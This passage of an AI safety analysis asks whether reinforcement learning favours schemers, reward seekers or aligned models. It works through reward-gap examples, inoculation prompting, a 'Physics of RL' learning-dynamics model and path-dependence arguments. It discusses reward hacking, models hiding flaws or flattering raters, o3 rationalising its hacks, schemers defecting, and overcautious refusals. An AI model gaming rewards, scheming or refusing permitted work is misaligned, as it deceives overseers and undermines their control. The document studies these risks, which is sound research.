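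$$0.01 \times (0.93 - 0.665) \times 0.5 \approx 0.0013.$$

This advantage is about half the one in the original worked example. The difference in hit rates is five times as large, but open conflicts between the grader and another party should be much rarer than vague requests. Neither model is a schemer or fully aligned, so the figure only illustrates the possible scale.

Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5 provides more direct evidence about reward. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in the model, and that steering the model's activity away from it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The changes were mainly in habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged and developers might not want. This fits the idea that models earn some reward by satisfying graders' quirks. But Anthropic did the steering in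 environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, so some of the lost reward may have come from exploits that an ungameable environment wouldn't have.

A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. This figure doesn't measure how often the awareness changed an answer, and an aligned model could be just as aware of its grader.

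### Stating the grading standard in the prompt

Developers could reduce the advantage by telling every model what the grader wants. For example, the cleanup request could include the developer's preference for the shortest readable version. An aligned model would then have a good reason to choose the shortened version, because the developer had asked for it. In the worked example, this would remove the 4 points of the hit-rate difference that came from ignorance of the grader's preferences, cutting the schemer's advantage from 0.0025 to 0.0005.

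Writing the standard down could also reveal quirks. A developer who had to write "add a comment above every line" would probably notice the problem and fix the grader. But this works only for preferences the developer knows about, and a reward model may favour long answers or a confident tone without anyone realising it.

Models don't always act on a grading standard in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference alongside an opposing one, models often ignored both and just did the coding task unless they were also told to consider each party's wishes. GPT-5.5 followed the grader's preference clearly when it was stated in the developer's message but only weakly when it was in the user's, while the o3 checkpoints responded most to statements in the user's message. In rare cases, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and did the opposite. This should be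 less likely with a standard that doesn't set the grader against anyone, but developers would need to check that models use it.

A larger drawback is that the training tasks become less like real requests. Users seldom attach a grading standard when they ask for a cleanup, so a model that is always given one in training gets little practice at working out what people mean. Developers could state the standard on only half of the ambiguous tasks, but the average advantage in the example would then be 0.0015, halfway between 0.0005 and 0.0025.

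Disclosure might also strengthen the tendency developers want to avoid: if following a stated grading standard always earns reward, training could teach models to look for one and put it above everything else. Saying that the developer prefers short, readable code may be safer than saying that short code scores higher. One experienced user reports informally that models given a score to raise become fixated on the number, but do better work when the same criteria describe what the user wants and no score is mentioned. Developers can go further and rewrite the whole instruction to match the reward, but then the model may learn to do something they never wanted.

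A detailed standard also makes a flawed grader easier to exploit. A model that knows the reward depends only on the number of lines might put the whole function on one unreadable line. An ungameable environment has no such flaw by definition, but in a real environment, stating the standard may reveal an exploit to models that the developers haven't found themselves.

The grader could instead give every reasonable reading the same score. This sets $s$ to zero, so knowing the grader's preference earns no extra reward. But the model then can't learn from the reward which kind of cleanup developers usually prefer, and a reading that the grader's designers didn't think of may still lose points.

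## Reward lost by aligned models whose values differ slightly from the training target

An aligned model can know exactly what the grader rewards and still prefer to do something slightly different. Suppose the developer says that all the meeting times in the list are valid, that the function will run millions of times a day, and that it should skip input checks to stay within a time limit. A model that is a little more thorough than the developer wants writes a function that checks each meeting time anyway. On the longest lists, the checks push the function past the limit. The function fails 16 of the 40 tests, and the model's reward falls from 1 to 0.6.

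The request is unambiguous, and the grader is right to deduct the 0.4 because the developer didn't want a slow function. The model loses reward because it cares slightly more about bad input than the developer does, which is a value departure. Similarly, an overcautious model might refuse to write a harmless password tester, and an overly honest one might list every small doubt in what should be a one-sentence summary. The refusals that Souly and colleagues recorded in two Claude models may be real departures, if the developers wanted that work done.

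A schemer that wants paperclips would earn the full reward here, even though its values are much further from the developer's. It doesn't care whether the function checks its inputs, so it leaves the checks out, as a reward seeker would. A model whose values differ slightly from the developer's can therefore earn less reward than one whose values differ completely.

### The size of the loss

If a departure affects 0.5 percent of training episodes and loses 0.4 of reward each time, the average loss is

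$$0.005 \times 0.4 = 0.002.$$

This loss reduces the aligned model's reward, so it contributes $-0.002$ to the reward gap. The loss is twice the estimated loss for a schemer that defects by mistake in one of every 1,000 episodes. Both inputs are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each.

| Episodes with a departure | Reward lost each time | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.002 |
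| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| 0.05% | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.008 |

The average loss also depends on the scoring rule. If the function had to pass all forty tests to earn any reward, each departure would lose the full reward, and the average loss would be 0.005.

A schemer may share some of the aligned model's habits, which would narrow the reward gap between them. For example, both models could have learned from the same human-written code to check inputs. If the schemer failed to override this habit in a quarter of the affected episodes, it would lose 0.0005 reward on average, and the gap would shrink from 0.002 to 0.0015.

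### Three routes to high reward

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a general reason to expect aligned models to have this problem. It compares three kinds of model using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus represents the internally aligned model, and follows the Bible because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther represents the corrigibly aligned model. He wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal represents the deceptively aligned model, which is a schemer. He follows the Bible to stay out of hell, though he would rather be doing mathematics.

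Hubinger assumes that training tasks are hard and varied enough that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. Early in training, a model has only rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Varied levels would expose this mistake, but each further refinement of the goal earns less extra reward than the one before. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including what its training rewards, so it can know more about the target than its values reflect. For example, the overly thorough coding model understands that the developer doesn't want checks but adds them anyway.

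An internally aligned model reaches full reward only once training has refined its values to match the target. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer, such as "whatever the developer wants", but the pointer can be slightly wrong. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that imprints on a person and keeps following them even after it learns which duck is its mother. Each error in the pointer lowers reward until training corrects it.

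A deceptively aligned model doesn't need this correction. It immediately uses whatever it learns about the target, because matching the target protects its long-term goal. Hubinger concludes that it performs as well as its understanding allows. He accepts that the extra reasoning makes such a model slower, but treats speed as a separate consideration.

A schemer's advantage is smaller against an aligned model with a good pointer, meaning one that wants to do whatever its developers turn out to want. Like a schemer, this model changes its behaviour as soon as it learns something new about their wishes. Developers already aim for something similar. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, practical alignment work mostly targets models that follow instructions in each context, rather than models that use their own judgment to pursue the developer's long-term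 interests. A model with a good pointer would lose reward only where the pointer was wrong, for example if it prioritised a company's general coding guidelines over the developer's request.

Carlsmith doubts that having a goal built in differs clearly from pointing to it. A model that values gold coins already has a concept of gold coins, so it arguably points to that concept. The argument about reward doesn't depend on this distinction, because either kind of aligned model can have values that differ slightly from the target. Hubinger's comparison also doesn't treat reward seekers as a separate category, though they use what they know about the target just as readily as schemers do. Aligned models with slightly different values therefore get less reward than both kinds of training-gaming model, but this doesn't favour schemers over reward seekers.

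### Playing the training game

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that ordinary training would favour models that aim at reward. Her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a powerful model called Alex on varied tasks with human feedback. Alex understands its training well, including the psychology of the people who rate it. When those people are mistaken, Alex gets more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex could also get more reward by flattering its raters or by focusing on the parts of a task they can easily check. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

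Most of these gains come from exploits, so an ungameable environment removes them. Cotra concludes that, in such an environment, honest obedience could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game. Even that would require that no training situation reward dishonesty in a way Alex might notice. Equal reward is even harder to reach when a model's values differ slightly from the training target, because a model can be honest and broadly obedient yet lose reward by being slightly too cautious on some tasks.

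How much reward these models lose depends on how varied the training tasks are. Cotra suggests in the essay's *Appendices* that developers could in principle design a narrow set of tasks on which being helpful, honest and harmless always earned the most reward. On a very varied set, a model gains more by working out how to maximise reward in each new situation, because simple rules that worked before fit some of the new tasks poorly. For example, a preference for adding input checks might never lower reward on ordinary coding exercises, but it would once the developer added tasks with strict time limits.

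### How strong the pressure is

A common reply to Cotra is that once a model reliably does what people want, there is very little pressure on it to value reward itself. Working out what pleases human raters isn't especially hard, so a model could learn good habits for pleasing them before it understood that it was being trained, and those habits would still work afterwards. Valuing reward would change the model's behaviour only where reward differed from what people wanted, which on this view happens mainly through errors and other rare events.

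Developers could increase the pressure by accident. They might tell a model that the reward now favours making people sad, and reverse the reward to match. A model that wanted to make people happy would do badly, while a reward seeker would switch to making them sad. In the Redwood Research essay *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders proposes doing something similar on purpose. Developers would occasionally change or invert the reward and tell the model, so that it learned to consider reward when choosing actions. This is meant to give the model a relatively safe desire for a high score that could absorb the effects of faulty rewards.

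The opposing view is that a model could do slightly better in almost every complex episode by thinking about reward and being less than fully candid, such as by hiding minor flaws in its work or telling raters what they want to hear. If this added 0.02 of reward in half of all episodes, the average gain would be 0.01, five times the loss from value departures in the main example. But these behaviors are also exploits, so the weak-pressure reply is more convincing in an ungameable environment than in the kind of training Cotra had in mind.

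In the main example, aligned and training-gaming models behave alike in 99.5 percent of episodes, so reward in those episodes can't favour one motive over the other. In the remaining 0.5 percent, leaving out the checks earns more reward, and a model can learn to leave them out without learning to seek reward.

### Correcting values, beliefs or habits

Training could correct the value itself. Each time the checks lowered the reward, gradient descent would weaken whatever had produced them, until the model cared about bad input only as much as the developer did. This would remove the loss and leave the model better aligned. But if nearly all the training tasks with bad input penalised checking, the correction could go too far and make the model careless.

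Training could instead change what the model believes about its developers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an aligned model that misses some reward because it won't write a special case to match a faulty test. Gradient descent might make the model believe that the developers want special cases, rather than make the model want them itself. These outcomes look the same in training, but if the developers later convince the model that they don't want special cases, a model with the mistaken belief should stop writing them, while a model that wants them would have a reason to continue.

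In an ungameable environment, correcting a model by changing its beliefs is fairly harmless because the new beliefs are true. For example, the developer does not want input checks in the meeting function. In ordinary training, rewards for exploits could teach the model false beliefs. Anders cites transcripts published by the AI evaluator METR in which o3 sometimes rationalised its reward hacking as what the user intended. A model that misdescribes its behaviour this way is harder to steer with instructions.

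Developers may also find it hard to tell whether a belief has really changed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model approved of reward hacking much more often, even when questioners challenged it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on coding problems with incorrect tests.

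Learning to cheat can make a model misbehave more generally, and the new belief failed to prevent this. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In another experiment, though, documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning shaped what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones. The experiment shows that a model can endorse a belief when asked while later training affects it as though it didn't hold that belief. The belief was implanted before reinforcement learning, and the experiment didn't test whether reinforcement learning itself corrects beliefs.

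Finally, small local habits could make up the lost reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that weaker, unintended motives could together help an otherwise aligned model where its main motive falls short. The coding model might keep its general concern about bad input but learn to leave out checks whenever a task has a time limit. This habit would take almost no extra reasoning and would not require a long-term goal.

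A model can apply a habit in the wrong place, though. If a hospital asked for a careful scheduling program that also had to run quickly, the model might leave out checks the hospital needed. Anders discusses reflexive reward hacks, such as always trying to exit a program before its tests run, and considers them easier to notice and train away than a general motive. This may also be true of an otherwise harmless habit that a model applies in the wrong place.

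### Changing the instructions

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change the training instructions to match what the grader rewards, which is called inoculation prompting. In the meeting example, they might add that the exercise is about speed and that another program has already checked the input. The aligned model then has a reason it accepts for leaving out the checks, so it earns full reward. Its concern about bad input no longer lowers its reward on this task, so there is no training pressure to weaken that concern. When the developers later remove the added instruction, the model should go back to checking.

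Most research on inoculation prompting concerns exploits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate answers that combined a useful skill with an unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, every example solution to a coding problem passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly after the instruction was removed than a model trained without it. With two of the four instructions tried, the model also solved more problems than it had before training.

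The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually protected against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could measure them usefully. In an experiment on models that agree with users too readily, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Adding such instructions to data without the unwanted behaviour didn't significantly reduce task performance, which is encouraging for developers who don't know exactly which tasks need them. However, it made one model worse at following instructions in general.

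Reinforcement learning results are also promising, though less consistent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models used a loophole in nearly 100 percent of attempts when an added sentence hinted at it, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. Jose and Stastny found that models trained to cheat with an inoculation prompt were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in a 2026 replication of earlier Anthropic work. They later agreed with a commenter that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

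The technique may work less well on realistic behaviour. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose reports that none of the simple prompts he first tried cleanly reduced the misalignment caused by a set of realistic reward hacks, and that complex traits needed more specific prompts. This makes the technique harder to apply to value departures, which may be subtle and varied. For example, a developer who hasn't noticed that a model is too thorough can't write an instruction that makes thoroughness unnecessary.

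Models can also learn to associate the behaviour with anything that resembles the added instruction. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under an instruction to be a malicious assistant. Prompts related to insecure code later triggered misaligned behaviour in these models, but not in the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar effect with an invented word that marked a "quarantine" environment. A prompt with that cue raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on scenarios similar to those in training and from 0.17 to 0.37 on less familiar ones. Negated versions of the prompt often triggered the behaviour too. A coding model trained with notes saying that its input had already been checked might likewise leave out checks after reading that nobody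 had checked the input.

Anders adds that inoculation may weaken as training goes on. Reading the added instruction takes some computation, and if the instruction always recommends the same behaviour, reinforcement learning may favour a model that behaves that way whether or not the instruction is there. Developers could reduce this risk by including tasks where the instruction is absent and the opposite behaviour earns reward, such as tasks with bad input and no note. The model would then still need to read the request.

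In the main example, if developers reworded 60 percent of the affected tasks and the new wording worked 90 percent of the time, they would prevent 54 percent of the departures and cut the average loss from 0.002 to about 0.0009. They would need to explain what they want in a way that the model accepts, because repeating an instruction it has already understood and overridden would probably achieve less.

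### Departures that training rarely tests

A departure from the training target that affects 0.5 percent of episodes seems easy to correct, since it would come up about 500 times in a run of 100,000 tasks. Carlsmith notes that before a model understands its situation, training penalises schemer-like goals whenever they lead it to give up reward. The same pressure should act on an aligned model's departures. If training corrects them this early, the model would gain no reward on these tasks by becoming a schemer later. Hubinger makes the same point about a model whose values match the target perfectly, but considers it unlikely that training would perfect a complex goal before the model understood its training.

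But training can correct the model only if the model tries something different. Jose and Stastny used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. When all the attempts earn nearly the same reward, the model stops learning from that task. If the overly thorough model adds checks in all eight of its attempts, each earns 0.6, and the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

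If the model leaves out the checks in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, the chance that at least one attempt in a group of eight leaves them out is $1-(1-q)^8$. The table gives the number of useful comparisons that 500 affected tasks would produce if $q$ stayed constant.

| Attempts without checks | Groups with a different attempt | Useful comparisons in 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 285 |
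| 1% | 7.7% | 39 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.4 |

In the first two rows, early comparisons would make leaving out the checks more common, which would speed up correction. In the last row, the departure would probably survive the whole run. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that many current models probably finish training without learning certain rewarded hacks because they never tried them. A firm refusal may be especially persistent because a model that always refuses a task is never rewarded for completing it.

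Departures could also survive because they are rare. If a model had 500 separate departures, each affecting one task in 100,000, each would come up about once in the run and lose only 0.000004 of reward on average. Together they would affect 0.5 percent of tasks and lose the same 0.002 as before, but correcting them individually would take a long time. A model that aimed at reward would avoid them all if it knew what each grader wanted, and this is the strongest argument that small departures favour training-gaming.

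Whether this happens depends on how far each correction generalises. If all 500 departures came from one tendency to be too thorough, penalising one would weaken the others, and training could correct them together without giving the model a new goal. If they had unrelated causes, each correction would fix less, and a general motive would have a larger advantage. Even then, that motive could be a stronger wish to follow instructions as written. In an ungameable environment with clear instructions, this would recover the same reward as scheming.

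## Differences in how fast each kind of model learns

Models with different motives can earn the same reward by the end of training but very different rewards earlier. Suppose the developer adds a new kind of calendar task to training. In some attempts, the model first works out what the tests probably check, which reminds it to handle cases such as an empty list. In others, it just writes the function. Neither approach uses an exploit. At first, the first approach earns 0.8 on average and the second earns 0.5. With enough practice, the model covers the same cases when it writes the function directly, and both approaches earn 1.

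While the 0.3 gap lasts, training makes thinking about the tests more common, and the more common approach gets more practice. The approach that leads early may therefore take over before the other catches up. A reward gap between schemers and aligned models could likewise affect which of them training produces, even if the gap closes completely by the end of training.

### Two routes to the same reward

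*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts into those that contain reward-seeking reasoning, meaning explicit thought about how to get reward, and those that don't. For environment $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning. The reward-seeking skill $s_i$ is the average reward of attempts that contain it, and the local skill $\ell_i$ is the average reward of attempts that don't. The expected reward is then

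$$J_i = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i,$$

and the skill gap is $s_i - \ell_i$.

An S-shaped function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, keeps all three quantities between 0 and 1, so that $p_i = \sigma(x_i)$, $s_i = \sigma(y_i)$ and $\ell_i = \sigma(z_i)$. Training changes $x_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ in the direction that raises expected reward. The equations below are a reconstruction from the post's description in words, with a dot for the rate of change:

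$$\dot{x}_i = \alpha_p \sum_j C^{p}_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)(s_j-\ell_j)$$

$$\dot{y}_i = \alpha_s \sum_j C^{s}_{ij}\; p_j\, s_j(1-s_j)$$

$$\dot{z}_i = \alpha_\ell \sum_j C^{\ell}_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\, \ell_j(1-\ell_j)$$

The three $\alpha$ values are learnabilities, which set how quickly training changes each quantity. The $C$ values measure transfer, meaning how much training in environment $j$ changes the model's behaviour in environment $i$, with $C_{ii} = 1$.

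In the first equation, reward-seeking reasoning spreads wherever it earns more than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to the share of attempts that use it, and improvement slows as the skill approaches 1. Both approaches can therefore reach full reward, so in this model they earn equal reward at the end of training but not at the beginning.

### A single environment

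Take the calendar task, with $s = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.5$, and suppose that only 1 percent of attempts start with reward-seeking reasoning. Set $\alpha_p = 1$, which just fixes the unit of time. The reward-seeking skill gets so little practice that it can be held at 0.8. Dividing the equation for $p$ by the one for $\ell$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\alpha_\ell}\cdot\frac{0.8-\ell}{\ell^2(1-\ell)^2}\,d\ell.$$

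The right side adds up to $0.83/\alpha_\ell$ as the local skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, where the gap closes. The left side has to add up to about 103 for reward-seeking reasoning to grow from 1 percent of attempts to half of them. If the local skill is as easy to learn as the tendency to seek reward ($\alpha_\ell = 1$), reward-seeking reasoning grows only from 1 percent to 1.008 percent before it loses its advantage. It reaches half only if $\alpha_\ell$ is below about 0.008, which means the local skill is more than 120 times harder to learn than the tendency to seek reward.

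Reward-seeking reasoning can also win without an initial skill gap if its skill improves fast enough, but this is difficult when the reasoning is rare. If it appears in 1 percent of attempts, the local skill gets 99 times as much practice, so $\alpha_s$ must be more than 99 times $\alpha_\ell$ for the reward-seeking skill to pull ahead.

### Why varied training helps the general route

Training in many environments can give a model practice that a single environment can't. Suppose there are $n$ similar environments, and that training in one has a fraction $c$ of its effect in each of the others. Each learnability is then effectively multiplied by $1+(n-1)c$, with a separate $c$ for each of the three quantities. If the habit of thinking about reward transfers fully and local skills don't transfer at all, the habit spreads $n$ times as fast as it would without transfer, while local skills improve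 no faster.

*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking reasoning wins the critical diversity. In the calendar example, with $\alpha_\ell = 1$ and the reward-seeking skill still held at 0.8, reward-seeking reasoning reaches half of all attempts before the gap closes if there are about this many environments:

| Initial share of reward-seeking attempts | Critical diversity |
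|---|---|
| 10% | 12 |
| 1% | 123 |
| 0.1% | 1,208 |

Each tenfold drop in the initial share requires about ten times as many environments. This agrees with the post's finding that the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A model that hardly ever thinks about reward could still become a reward seeker if developers trained it on enough different tasks.

The post also simulates environments that differ from one another. Transfer depends on how similar two environments are, and starting skills and learnabilities vary at random. The result holds as long as reward-seeking reasoning has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The slope of the line was similar across three ways of arranging the environments. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations rescale the distances between environments to keep the critical diversity in a convenient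 range.

Even in the simple version, the critical diversity depends heavily on the inputs. If local skills transfer 0.5 percent as well as the habit of thinking about reward, the critical diversity at an initial share of 1 percent rises from 123 to about 320 environments. If they transfer more than roughly 0.8 percent as well, no number of environments is enough. The size of the initial skill gap matters even more. The estimated advantage from knowing a grader's preferences was 0.0025, and a gap that small would require about 2 million environments.

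These last figures assume that the reward-seeking skill never improves. If it does improve, and transfers fully while local skills don't transfer, reward-seeking reasoning doesn't need an initial advantage. At an initial share of 1 percent, $n$ environments give the reward-seeking skill $0.01n$ units of practice for every 0.99 that each local skill gets. With more than 99 environments and equal learnabilities, it pulls ahead from an exact tie. This is the more plausible way for varied training to favour reward seeking in an ungameable environment, where large initial gaps may be rare.

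### What the result depends on

*Physics of RL* says that its assumptions may be unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the task by one route doesn't help with the other. But a model that has worked out what the tests check still has to write the function, which would take the same coding skill as any other attempt. The post also mentions a variant in which local practice improves the reward-seeking route, but reward-seeking practice doesn't improve the local one. According to the post, reward seeking should win more easily in that variant.

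A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. If reward-seeking reasoning mostly relies on local skill, training would do little to develop it, because improving the local skill directly would be easier. The commenter wanted the model to account for the resources each skill requires. This could favour either route, since one general skill might be easier to learn than a thousand local ones, but reasoning about reward also takes up part of every attempt. The post sets aside this second effect, including any penalty on length.

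Another commenter thought the model formalised the intuition well but questioned whether reward-seeking skill is easier to learn. Thinking about reward might lead a model to try effective strategies and apply lessons from one task to another. But a narrower drive, such as wanting short functions, might bring the best strategy to mind more readily. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The most important objection for aligned models is that reward seeking isn't the only habit that transfers between tasks. One commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with reward. Working out what the developer wants is just as general, and in an ungameable environment it leads to the same answer as working out what the grader rewards, except where a request is ambiguous. The model of learning has no separate category for this habit. When an aligned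 model thinks carefully about what a request means, its attempt is counted as "local", along with habits that work on only one task. The argument from varied training is therefore a good reason to expect general motives to beat narrow habits, but a much weaker reason to expect reward seeking to beat alignment.

The model in *Physics of RL* also doesn't distinguish reward seekers from schemers, since it counts any AI that habitually reasons about getting reward, whatever the motive. OpenAI notes that it may be hard to say definitively which of the two an AI is, even when its reasoning is visible. Redwood's *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* suggests that AIs that start seeking reward may want it beyond the episode by default, because they identify with their weights rather than with a single running copy. If so, some of the growth that *Physics of RL* predicts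 would be growth in something close to scheming.

A schemer might not need to think about reward on most tasks. One commenter imagined a model that learned a slightly wrong goal and behaved well because good behaviour served that goal. The reply was that a model trying to protect its goals from training has to reason about training at some point, but a model trying only to pass a safety test before deployment might not need to.

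### When the motives are tied from the start

If aligned and scheming models earn the same reward and learn equally fast, the model above doesn't predict which will win. Geodesic Research, an AI safety non-profit in Cambridge, England, studies how a model's starting point affects what reinforcement learning does to it. In a 2026 post, it analyses a simple model of this case.

A model chooses strategy $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, which depends on an adjustable number $\theta_a$ for each strategy:

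$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

If strategy $a$ earns an average reward of $r_a$, and $\bar{r} = \sum_b \pi_b r_b$ is the average over all strategies, then following the slope of expected reward gives

$$\dot{\theta}_a = \pi_a\,(r_a - \bar{r}).$$

The bracket is the strategy's advantage, and $\pi_a$ is how often the model tries the strategy. Two strategies that earn equal reward have the same advantage, so the one the model tries more often gets a larger boost and becomes even more common. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics".

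Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model fails 90 percent of its coding tasks. It succeeds with an aligned motive in 6 percent of attempts and with a scheming motive in 4 percent, and both kinds of success earn the same reward. The equation then takes it through these stages:

| Aligned | Scheming | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 91% | 8% | 1% |
| 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

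Swapping the first two numbers in the top row would produce a schemer instead. The success rate would rise along exactly the same curve, so the developer would see no difference. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different initial motives were also indistinguishable in training, but only those that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proved that the leader's ratio to an equally good rival keeps rising as long as some worse strategy remains, but left open whether the leader ends up with everything. In this equation it does, because the $\theta$ values have a constant sum. Those of the worse strategies fall without limit, so at least one other must rise without limit. It can't be a rival's, because each rival's $e^{-\theta}$ exceeds the leader's by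 a fixed amount, which keeps the rival's $\theta$ bounded above.

Small differences in reward take a long time to overcome such a lead. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that the best-rewarded strategy always wins eventually. If success earns 1 for the aligned motive and 1.001 for the scheming one, the schemer overtakes from its start of 4 percent against the aligned motive's 6 percent. But this happens only once failures have fallen to about 1.4 in 100,000, which takes more than 3,000 times as long as reaching the table's third row. The same holds if the schemer starts ahead and the aligned motive earns 0.001 more. Geodesic suggests that an honest motive might win from far behind, because schemers sometimes defect and so explain good behaviour less well. With a reward gap this small, the equation makes that unlikely within any realistic training run.

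Chance can also give one motive an early lead, because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, and one motive may happen to turn up more often in the first few batches. Geodesic simulated training runs that began with an even mix of two equally good strategies. The runs ended with very different mixtures, though they varied less with larger batches and smaller steps. Training the same model twice could therefore produce a schemer once and an aligned model the other time. How this noise compares with a small, steady reward gap is a separate question.

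The simple equation treats each strategy as fixed, so training can make schemers less common but can't turn a schemer into an aligned model through small changes. It also leaves out improvement with practice, which *Physics of RL* includes. Geodesic says that its results don't prove language models behave this way.

### Evidence from language models

Barzdukas and colleagues trained small language models to act like such mixtures. In the simplest case, Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, learned to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Each character appeared about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and its accuracy on B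 fell from 40 percent to zero, although the same questions appeared under both labels.

Alice earned more reward than Bob in that training, so the experiment shows selection by reward and doesn't involve a tie. A second experiment does. The researchers gave the model three characters, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The characters supplied 80, 15 and 5 percent of the initial training examples. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer those questions, so they earned equal reward, but the 2025 character had been three times as common in the initial examples. Afterwards the model used the 2025 character 81 percent of the time. It still did badly on questions labelled 2026, which the 2026 character would have answered.

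The starting-conditions model predicts that outcome, but the experiment used only one initial mixture, so it can't show how the outcome depends on the mixture. The characters are also artificial, since they announce themselves by name and differ only in which labels they refuse. In the exact tie that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues created, a model's initial traits influenced the outcome, which gives the starting-conditions model some support from a more natural difference.

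### Whether an early lead lasts

Both toy models assume that the path training takes affects which kind of model it ends with, but Carlsmith points out that it may not. If gradient descent favours one kind of model strongly enough, and can always find a way from one kind to another, then enough training leads to the favoured kind whatever came first. Training might produce a schemer early and then turn it into a reward seeker, which has less reasoning to do. Or it might produce a reward seeker first and then turn it into a schemer, whose goal can be simpler. Carlsmith has the impression that people who worry about schemers usually assume instead that a schemer appears early and then stops training from turning it into another kind of model.

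A schemer could appear early if the model acquires a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training. Training can penalise the goal until the model gains that understanding, but Carlsmith notes that developers may not think of every long-term goal that correlates with reward, and may not know when the model comes to understand its situation. He adds that a model trained on much of the internet may be close to that understanding from the beginning.

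Another possibility is that a model understands its training but still wants something that earns slightly less than full reward, like the coding model that adds too many input checks. Gradient descent then makes whichever change recovers the missing reward most easily. Many different goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to the model's current goal. For example, a model that wants gold coins during the episode would only need to start wanting them after the episode too.

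Carlsmith calls this the "nearest max-reward goal" argument and takes it seriously, but he sees two weaknesses. First, gradient descent changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to raise the reward, and a model that cares slightly more about the distant future may earn nothing extra until it cares enough to scheme. Second, earlier training has already pointed the model towards the intended goal, so correcting the last small error may be an easier change than adding a plan to gain power. The second weakness is especially serious in an ungameable environment, because the corrected goal would also earn full reward.

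If goals change in small steps like these, each motive's initial share matters less than in the toy models, because training can turn one motive into another, not just make it rarer. The starting point would still matter, but mainly through how close the model's first goal is to the intended one.

### Experiments that could test the models

*Physics of RL* argues that its assumptions probably can't be checked by studying an existing large training run, because too much changes at once. It proposes small controlled experiments instead. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, then fine-tune a model to reason that way in a chosen share of attempts. They would train on each task alone to see whether a larger skill gap makes this reasoning spread faster, and test on the remaining tasks to measure transfer. They would then train on larger and larger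 sets of tasks.

The scaling law's clearest prediction is that a model starting with a tenth the share of reward-seeking reasoning will need about ten times as many environments before that reasoning takes over. If the number hardly changes, or varied training makes no difference, the theoretical model is wrong about language models. A better version of the experiment would add a third kind of attempt, in which the model reasons about what the developer wants. If this reasoning spread as readily as reward-seeking reasoning, variety in training would not threaten alignment.

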